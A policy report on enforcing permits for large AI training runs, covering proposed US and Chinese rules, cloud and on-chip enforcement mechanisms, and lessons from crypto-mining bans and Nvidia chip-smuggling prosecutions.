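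The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or hacking. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to test it with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then notify the office and send it the results. The official in charge could have opened a review lasting up to 90 days. The bill allowed deployment to be prohibited only if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, so a past unauthorised training run would not have been enough.

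A developer whose model failed would have received an explanation and could have fixed the model and asked for a second review. It could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Each route had a 90-day limit, so a developer might have waited about six months in total for a final answer.

The bill's penalties had a serious flaw, because a developer that never notified the office would have risked less than one that applied, was refused and deployed anyway. Knowingly deploying a model that the office had prohibited would have carried up to 10 years in prison, but the office could prohibit a model only after a review, which began when the developer sent its notice. A developer that never sent one would have risked a fine of up to $1 million a day but no prison sentence under the bill. A permit law can avoid this by making it an offence to deploy without approval, whether or not the developer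 has applied.

The bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to end either, although the Secretary could have set timetables by regulation. The bill gave the office no power to withdraw its consent if a model turned out to be dangerous after release, so the Attorney General would have had to ask a court to intervene. Its definition of deployment excluded internal use.

Senator Hawley's bill, which includes the daily fines described earlier, has a different weakness. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would only require developers to take part in the Department of Energy's tests. A developer whose model failed could apparently still release it.

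### The Center for AI Policy's model acts

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote two model laws for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. Congress has enacted neither. The first, published in *Model Legislation* (2024), combined permits with hardware monitoring, new liability rules and emergency powers. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, partly by training compute, and required permits for the more dangerous ones.

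The second version, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) called the Responsible AI Act, uses private auditors. Before a developer could receive a deployment permit, independent auditors would have to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards. The office could therefore withhold the permit until the developer fixed a particular weakness, without rejecting the whole model. It would need fewer engineers of its own, but it would depend on auditors whom developers might choose and pay.

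The 2025 act also changed the trigger for needing a permit. It exempts systems with only limited uses and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. A company that spent $138 million on the example run and trained nothing else would need no permit, even though the run reaches 10^26 FLOP. As chips become cheaper, a spending threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Spending is also harder for the regulator to check than compute, because a developer can dispute which salaries, failed experiments and discounts count as training costs.

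### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Standard reports that under the Sanders-Casar bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the 10^25 threshold, or deploy one that was not yet public, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Developers would have no permit to apply for during this pause. A president who opposed AI development could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty.

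News reports differ on what companies would have to do before developing or deploying a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval before deployment. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans to the department before development. Tom's Guide says companies would need government authorisation to develop a qualifying model, and The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* says they would need permission before training.

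This difference would determine whether the department could stop a run for lack of a permit. Submitting a plan would only notify the department, so a developer could start training the same day.

The department would have to refuse any application to build artificial superintelligence, which the bill bans permanently, so the definition would determine which applications it must refuse. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. Both also cover systems able to disempower humanity. A model that equalled human experts without surpassing them could fall under the first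 definition but not the second.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. If the department read "deceive humans" broadly, it might have to refuse permits for almost every advanced chatbot, since chatbots can write convincing lies on request. Far fewer models would fail if it required evidence that a model deceives people against its developer's instructions. Choosing between these readings would give the department a lot of power over which companies could continue.

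A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide. Forfeiture could end the developer's ownership of an illegally trained model, which a fine alone would not do. The sponsors call the penalty for companies a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

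Individuals could face a ten-year ban from the industry. This would stop the managers of a banned company from opening a new one and give them a personal reason to obey. Drug law is harsher, permanently barring anyone convicted of a serious crime connected with drug approval from working for a company that has an approved drug or a pending application.

The bill has little chance of passing before it lapses on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The News International describes an incoming Democratic majority in Congress as eager to restrain AI, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the majority's agenda. It is unclear whether more moderate Democrats would support the bill.

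### Making the newest chips depend on oversight

A bar on permits does not affect a company that never applies, but such a company still needs chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let a developer accumulate large numbers of the newest AI chips only if it takes part in oversight. This oversight would eventually require permission before very large training runs and again before release. He thinks governments could do this because the chip supply is concentrated. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

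The proposal would give secretive companies a reason to apply, but it would work much better on future purchases than on chips that companies already own. A developer with 30,000 chips that refused to take part could still repeat the 96-day example run. A run ten times larger would take the same chips more than two and a half years. To finish it in 96 days, the developer would need about 270,000 more chips of the same type, and the government could block the sale. The restriction would therefore limit how quickly the developer could grow, but wouldn't stop it from training.

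The company could try to rent the chips instead, so cloud providers would have to follow the same rule. The company could also buy chips from a reseller or smuggle them in. Belfield proposes a register that gives every advanced chip its own identity, with random checks on who has it. He accepts that his proposals would be much less effective if developers could achieve the same results with less compute, or spread training over many distant sites.

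American export rules already use access to chips in this way against some foreign buyers. No federal law specifically makes domestic sales depend on taking part in AI oversight, so Congress would probably have to create that power. Belfield would also apply the condition to whole countries, which could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill, still before the U.S. Senate, would similarly restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

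### China's filing requirement

China already refuses AI services access to the public. The security assessment and algorithm filing have been compulsory since August 2023, under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Both apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots.

Chinese officials examine a service and can withhold its registration, so a "filing" works much like a permit, although the word suggests a notification. A technical document from 2024 asks developers to show, for example, that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, and a company can fail for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 filed services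 by the end of 2024.

A company that launches without filing risks a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses to do so or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service. Local offices have ordered unfiled websites to stop, and the regulator can have foreign services blocked. In June 2025 the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign whose targets included unregistered services. It did not say how many of those products had simply failed to file.

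App stores help enforce China's rules. Shortly before the rules took effect in 2023, Apple removed around 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. An unregistered company may still have a working model and the chips to run it, but it loses the usual ways of reaching Chinese customers. A government with less control over the internet would find it harder to keep an unapproved foreign chatbot away from its citizens.

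The rules do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing under the rules.

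## Can cloud providers or the chips themselves carry out an order?

If a developer keeps training without a permit or against a stop order, and officials cannot enter the data centre, the cloud company that rents out the chips could cut the developer off. Manufacturers could also build chips that slow down or stop when they lack official authorisation. Cloud companies can already cut customers off, but no AI chip on sale is known to need a regulator's permission to run.

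### Cutting off a customer

Heim and colleagues describe several ways for a cloud provider to enforce a rule. Before a run starts, the law could forbid the provider from supplying enough chips for a run above the threshold until the customer shows a permit. The provider could then cap the customer's total use. At the speed assumed in the example run, a permit for 2 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 5.8 million chip-days, and the provider's system would stop assigning chips once the customer had used that many chip-days.

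This limit keeps customers within the permit only if their chips run no faster than assumed. A customer whose chips ran at their full rated speed could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same number of chip-days. If the provider set the limit using the rated speed, nobody could exceed the permit this way, but most developers would run out of chip-days before using all the computing their permit allows. To get more, they would have to show the provider how fast their chips actually run.

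If an agency suspects a violation but cannot yet prove it, the provider can reduce the customer's capacity while the agency investigates, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment. Suppose the provider withdraws half of the example developer's 30,000 chips on day 48. The remaining 48 days of work would then take about 96 days. This gives the agency almost seven more weeks to investigate, and an innocent developer loses time but keeps its model.

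The provider can also end the job or close the account. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, because providers control the hardware and already do this. Acting against one model is much harder. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that a provider could not identify the model a customer was running without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop one model might therefore have to cut off everything the customer runs, or trust the customer to stop the right job. The agency would also have to alert other providers, since the developer could take a saved copy of the model elsewhere.

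### Who decides, and who bears the cost of a mistake?

A provider can see roughly how much computing a customer does, but usually not whether the customer has met the conditions of its permit. It therefore makes sense for the provider to check that the customer has a permit and for the agency to decide whether the customer has violated it. Heim and colleagues also separate these roles. An agency might order a provider to cut off a customer because of intelligence the provider has never seen, and a provider that notices a violation might only report it.

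Cloud providers can act without an order by writing safety rules into their contracts. This is faster, but a customer that loses access to chips under a contract has no right to the hearing that an agency would normally have to offer.

Cloud providers also have a strong financial reason not to act. The example run would earn a provider about $138 million in rent. If 30% of that is profit, a provider that turns the developer away gives up about $41 million, perhaps to a less careful competitor. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the fine for supplying an unpermitted run would have to exceed about $83 million to outweigh that profit. A permit law therefore needs penalties for providers as well as developers.

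Large penalties could make cloud providers too quick to cut customers off. A developer cut off by mistake during training can resume later if the provider lets it save a checkpoint. Wrongly cutting off a company that serves the public does more harm, because its customers lose the service at once. The law could require a warning and a fast appeal except in emergencies, and could protect providers from lawsuits when they obey an official order in good faith. American banks have similar protection when they report suspicious clients.

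The United States has no general power to make cloud providers carry out such an order. The customer-identity rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have let the government make providers restrict foreign customers with a pattern of malicious hacking. Heim and colleagues noted that no explicit authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and that the proposed powers did not cover American developers.

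### What the November 2026 export rule asks of data centres

The new export rule gives foreign data centres a limited role as enforcers, because they need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave centres already serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without a licence face restrictions on future chip exports.

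National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres combined, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading one customer's work over several sites. The Bureau can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence to supply a particular centre. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use, which gives the supplier a reason to refuse the sale.

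The rule will be very expensive for some operators. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres were built in countries near China to rent computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips. Under the rule, these centres must seek permission for such rentals. Congress could settle the doubts about the Bureau's authority by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which includes limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

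A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider, but it may rent the building that houses them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended the Singapore-based company's contract in April and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 49,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Megaspeed is under investigation over suspected chip diversion and denies wrongdoing. The landlord is not known to have acted on a government order, but a permit law could let an agency issue one to a company that supplies a building or its power. The largest developers also own their buildings, so an agency would have to act through the electricity supplier or the chips.

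### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. In one common design, the chip contains a secret key for signing messages, and the check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it immediately.
3. The server confirms from the signature which chip replied, and measures the delay.
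4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back,

greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Radio links can be up to 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond rather than 100. The limit would then be 750 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

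A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away or next door on a congested network. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area, but a slow reply on its own justifies an inspection rather than a penalty. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key, the signature would no longer prove which device had replied.

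A permit agency would mainly use this to find out which country's law applies and which data centre should receive an order. It does not show what the chip is computing.

### A chip that needs a licence to run

On-chip licensing goes further, because the chip would run at full capacity only while it held a valid digital authorisation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include remote enforcement through hardware in a list of possible policies, though they disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. A simple version would work like this:

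1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a way to recognise the regulator's digital signature.
2. A developer with a permit asks the regulator for licences for the chips it plans to use.
3. The regulator signs a small file for each chip, stating how many operations it may perform.
4. The chip checks the signature, runs at full speed, and counts its operations.
5. When the chip reaches its limit, it slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

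The regulator enforces a stop order by not issuing the next licence. This requires no signal to the chip, so disconnecting the data centre from the internet would not keep the run going.

How quickly the run stops depends on the size of each licence. In the example run, a week's work is about 2.4 × 10^20 operations per chip. If the regulator issues licences for this amount, the developer needs 14 per chip, and a stop order issued just after a renewal still lets it complete another 7% of the run. With 30-day licences, it could complete another 31%. Daily licences would reduce this to 1%, but if the licensing system failed for more than a day, every chip that depended on it would stop.

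The chip counts operations without identifying the model they are for. If a developer uses the same chips to train a new model and to serve customers, withholding the licences stops both. Sastry and colleagues also list physical limits on the connections between chips, which might avoid this problem. Small groups of chips with slow connections could still serve users, but tens of thousands of such chips could not efficiently train one large model.

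Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. The licence would be verified before a chip could connect (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The bill could be the first attempt to write something like on-chip licensing into American law.

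### Which of these functions exist?

| Function | Status, December 2026 | Could it stop a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a customer's cloud account | In routine use | Yes, at that provider |
| Estimating a chip's location with software | Available for Nvidia data-centre chips | No |
| Proving that a chip is genuine and its setup unaltered | Available on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | No |
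| Requiring a chip to signal its location when it comes online | Proposed; Nvidia reportedly considers it feasible | No |
| Making a chip slow down for one kind of work | Nvidia sold gaming cards that did this from 2021 | Partly; the limit proved unreliable |
| Running only with a regulator's licence | Proposed | Yes |

NVIDIA (2026) presents its location software, Fleet Intelligence, as a tool for monitoring and optimising large groups of chips. It estimates where the chips are from the data they report and from network delays. Customers install the software themselves, and it cannot switch chips off or change how they behave (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

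On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The operators would use it to show American export inspectors which chips they have and where. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the company gave no timetable. The check that a chip is genuine does not work on the older Hopper generation, including the H100s in the example run.

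TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips counted by Epoch AI. The article also says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing the software. American data centres do not have to use it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some of this monitoring a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good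 chance of becoming law, but it had not done so by early December.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill's sponsors describe this as location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. However, the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also allows periodic audits of the buyer's site. The department could therefore send inspectors with a list of serial numbers instead of requiring new technology. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to install a remote off-switch, and that the department could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

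Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The concern is reasonable, but the department could presumably require short-notice visits in its detailed rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. As a cosponsor of the bill, he has an interest in saying this, and the representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not comment. But its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that at least some tracking is practical.

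The act would do little to enforce a compute permit directly. It covers exported chips, so it wouldn't affect a developer training in Texas without a permit. Even abroad, officials would learn where the chips are but not whether anyone is using them to train a model. The act would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, which could include stronger controls on the chips themselves.

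### How long would a new requirement take to cover most AI computing?

A rule for new chips does not cover chips already sold. Companies can add monitoring software to some older chips, but a secure licensing system would probably need new circuits. How fast coverage grows therefore depends on the number of new chips.

Epoch AI has published estimates in which the world's AI computing power doubles every seven to ten months. If every new chip has the required function from a certain date and no old chips retire, then after t months

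share of computing power covered = 1 − 2^(−t/D),

where D is the doubling time in months. At the end of one doubling time, the new chips provide as much computing power as all the old ones.

| Doubling time | Half covered after | 90% covered after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 33 months |
| 24 months, if growth slows | 24 months | 80 months |

These periods start when manufacturers begin selling only compliant chips. If designing, testing and producing those chips took two years from the passage of a law, half of the world's computing power would be covered a little under three years after passage, and 90% after four to five years. A requirement that software could meet might start within a year. Coverage would grow slightly faster as old chips wear out.

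The estimate also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a fifth of new computing power came from companies that ignored the rule, perhaps in China, coverage would take 10 to 14 months to reach 50% and would never exceed 80%.

Even 90% coverage would leave many chips uncontrolled. If the existing 20.2 million chips are about as fast as H100s, they could equip more than 650 sites like the one in the example. Companies often spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years, so chips sold just before the rule took effect could run well into the 2030s. But leading developers will need large numbers of the newest chips to train the largest models, so a licensing rule would reach them years before it reached everyone who could train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

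### Security flaws and misuse of an off-switch

An owner that wants to defeat a chip's controls has years of physical access to the chip. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that were supposed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model. A permit system would need much stronger protection, and one design flaw could affect every chip of the same type. The manufacturer might be unable to fix a flaw in the circuits without replacing the chips.

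The regulator's signing key would be another target. A thief could use it to license any number of chips, and replacing a stolen key across millions of chips could interrupt lawful work.

A government could also misuse the system. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect because the company obeyed it. With on-chip licensing, a government could stop a company's computing without the company's cooperation and before a court had heard the case. It could use this power against a political opponent at home or another country in a trade dispute. Foreign buyers are already wary. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having installed. If buyers turned to manufacturers whose chips had no off-switch, the controls would cover less of the world's computing.

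Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls and adding legal safeguards to the rest. They also list arrangements in which several parties jointly control risky training runs. If a licence needed signatures from a regulator, a court and an independent body, any one of them could halt a run by refusing to sign. If any two signatures were enough, no single body could authorise a run, and halting one, even in an emergency, would require two bodies to agree to withhold their signatures.

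## What do cryptocurrency-mining rules and chip export licences show?

No agency is known to have enforced a compute permit for AI training, but governments have tried to control other scattered computing hardware. China banned cryptocurrency mining, Iran and Kazakhstan license it, and the United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips. These rules have been in place long enough to show how people evade them.

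Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, pays new coins to the miner who first finds a number that passes a mathematical test, which can only be done by repeated guessing. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of all the guesses, so miners run specialised machines day and night and spend heavily on electricity.

The hash rate is the number of guesses all the machines together make per second. It is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), and 1 EH/s is 10^18 guesses a second.

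### China's ban in 2021

China had 69.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to a University of Cambridge estimate cited by Fortune (2021). Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that this share was already falling sharply before the government's crackdown in June 2021. It was about half before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

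Officials looked for cryptocurrency mines mainly through their electricity use. Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines and search for others, and Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tip-offs. Once officials found a mine, it lost its power and had to close.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the reported results:

| Date | China's share | Hash rate in China |
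|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | About 40 EH/s |

The last figure follows from the centre's other data. The United States had 70.97 EH/s in January 2022, or 37.84% of the total, so the whole network ran at about 188 EH/s. China's share fell slightly between September and January, but the amount of mining there rose by about 30%.

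The centre gets its data from mining pools, which are groups of miners that combine their guesses and divide the coins. A pool can see each member's internet address, and so roughly where the member is. Four pools supplied these figures, though one stopped in November 2021. The estimate can be wrong if miners in other pools are spread differently across countries, or if miners hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. For example, the data place 3.06% of mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, though the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

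The centre doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in the month before September. It thinks many of them never stopped mining and instead routed their traffic through foreign countries that summer. Rerouting slows a connection, which costs a miner money, so they had a reason to switch back to Chinese addresses once they felt safe. If the centre is right, the ban never reduced mining to zero, and the sudden recovery in September was mostly a change in the locations that pools recorded.

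The centre's data also imply that the network ran at roughly 150 EH/s in January 2021. If China had half of that, its mining fell from about 75 to 40 EH/s over the year. This crude comparison suggests that the ban removed about half of the country's mining.

Much of the rest moved abroad. The network's total hash rate fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 and recovered to 194 EH/s by 21 December, close to its level before the ban. By the end of August, the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021).

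### Iran's licences and seizures

Iran has licensed cryptocurrency mining since 2019, and miners need a permit from the Ministry of Industries. According to Digital Money Box's *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs*, permit holders pay the higher export price for electricity, while households get subsidised power. Miners who obey the law therefore pay more for electricity, their most important input.

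Most cryptocurrency miners in Iran did not apply for a licence. Fortune reported that 85% of Iranian mining was unlicensed in 2021, and that the 50 licensed centres used 209 megawatts between them. If those centres accounted for the other 15%, unlicensed miners were using nearly 1,200 megawatts.

The state electricity company, Tavanir, searches for illegal mines with the police, and the government has also used informers. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the mines are hard to find because mosques, schools and hospitals receive free power and many poor neighbourhoods have no meters, so nobody sees an unusual bill. The head of a licensed mining company told the newspaper that miners rent several empty apartments and put a few machines in each.

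When Iranian officials find an illegal mine, they confiscate the machines. Forkast reported that by late 2021 Tavanir had identified 5,380 illegal farms and seized 216,758 pieces of hardware, or about 40 per farm. In March 2025 Tavanir announced that the authorities had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, which had used an estimated 800 megawatts (Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025)).

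These figures cover only the machines officials found, and nobody knows how many they missed. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* reports that smugglers bring machines in by boat, so seized ones can be replaced. Tavanir was also under pressure over power cuts, so it had a reason to emphasise how much electricity illegal miners used.

In the Cambridge data, Iran's hash rate fell from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, which appears to be a much greater success. Even with old, inefficient machines, 0.23 EH/s would use only about 23 megawatts, a ninth of what the licensed centres alone had used in 2021. Some miners had probably switched off because of temporary winter restrictions, and others were probably using VPNs to hide their location.

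Iran's government could control licensed miners much more easily than illegal ones because the licensed miners had followed the rules, so it knew their addresses. In June 2022 it cut power to 118 licensed farms to save electricity for the summer, while illegal miners carried on (Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*).

### Kazakhstan's licensing law

Kazakhstan attracted many of the miners who left China, and by August 2021 it had 18.1% of the world's hash rate. Power shortages followed, and the country passed a licensing law in February 2023.

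Kazakhstan's law (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023) requires a miner to hold a three-year licence and work through an accredited pool whose equipment is in the country. The pool reports to the government and the tax authorities, while officials keep a register of mining machines and carry out inspections. A pool resembles the cloud companies that might report on AI developers, because it can measure each customer's work without entering the customer's building.

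Miners must also buy their electricity within quotas set by the Ministry of Energy and from a short list of sources, such as renewable energy and imports (KPMG, 2023). Those who sell their coins in Kazakhstan must sell a minimum proportion through licensed exchanges, which gives the authorities another record of their income. In *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023), Morgan Lewis expected the minimum to rise from 50% to 75% in 2025, but the amended law keeps it at 50%.

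The ministry can suspend a licence for one to six months, for example if the miner gave false information to get it or failed to fix a violation after an inspection. Only a court can revoke a licence.

The law has led some miners to register. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* (2026) reports 78 registered companies, the most since late 2023. Between 2023 and May 2026, licensed miners produced about 7,200 bitcoins and paid 35 billion tenge in taxes, mostly on imported machines. Their output fell from about 3,400 bitcoins in 2024 to 2,300 in 2025. They produced 520 in the first five months of 2026.

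Part of that fall comes from Bitcoin's built-in rules rather than a failure of the law. In April 2024 those rules halved the number of new coins, so a miner with the same share of the network now earns half as many. Kazakhstan's licensed miners produced about 1.4% of the roughly 164,000 new coins that miners received worldwide in 2025. The Cambridge estimate of the country's share in January 2022, which included unlicensed mining, was 13.2%. The worldwide network has grown a great deal since then, but many of the country's miners must have closed, left or gone underground.

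There is no good estimate of how many miners went underground. The national financial watchdog found that some illegal farms had stolen as much electricity as a large city uses (cited by CryptoRank). In those cases the authorities confiscated digital assets worth only $642,000 (Crypto News Navigator). Unregistered mining remains a serious problem for the authorities.

### What does a chip export licence require?

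Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. When deciding on an application, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers who is involved and whether the chips might end up with the Chinese military. The requirement still applies after a chip is sold abroad, so a Malaysian company that bought one legally needs permission to send it on to China. The US government has also changed what it will approve. In December 2025, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China.

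The November 2026 rule that limits remote access also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports stating the buyer, the destination and the number of chips (National Law Review). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except in deals between approved companies.

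A guide on Mondaq lists the penalties for breaking the export rules. The civil fine is up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government usually does not have to prove intent. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from trading in goods the rules cover. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

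Denying export privileges resembles the bar on permit applications discussed earlier and has the same weakness. It could ruin a server manufacturer that depends on American chips, but a smuggler with a shell company can register another. The Commerce Department also has to be willing to use its powers. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism because the department had not put Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, on the Entity List.

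The expected fine is no larger than the profit a smuggler could make before expenses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so someone who buys $100 million worth of servers could make $50 million to $100 million before expenses. The maximum fine would be $200 million, but Epoch AI's central guess is that only about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. Even if every discovery led to the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $50 million, which matches the lowest profit and is half the highest, so any further deterrence has to come from the risk of prison.

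The Bureau has few resources to raise that chance. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau's annual budget for enforcing all export controls was $55 million.

### The main prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The cases below include allegations that no court has yet ruled on. Most of the details come from EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) and Epoch AI's list of cases.

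| Case | Scale | Alleged method | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Hundreds of chips | A property company with no completed property deals acted as the buyer | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | 1,776 H100s | A warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand | Plea deal |
| Super Micro Computer, New York | $2.5 billion of servers, over half of which may have reached China | Dummy servers and false serial numbers | Broker pleaded guilty; co-founder pleaded not guilty; another defendant at large |
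| Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300 million of servers | False paperwork, with shipments through Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers with B300 chips | Not reported | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes wire transfers from China to the suppliers in the Janford case. In the Earthmade case, one order of 27 servers with H100 chips cost $7.6 million in total (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). At that price, with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, a little over a quarter of the number in the example training run.

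In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived inspectors by showing them non-working dummies in place of servers that had already gone to China. A recording allegedly shows the broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines the night before a Commerce Department visit in December 2025. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee about an earlier news investigation that described the same trick. In that case, smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines. An inspector who checks a list of numbers on an agreed date can miss this, which is a good reason for short-notice visits.

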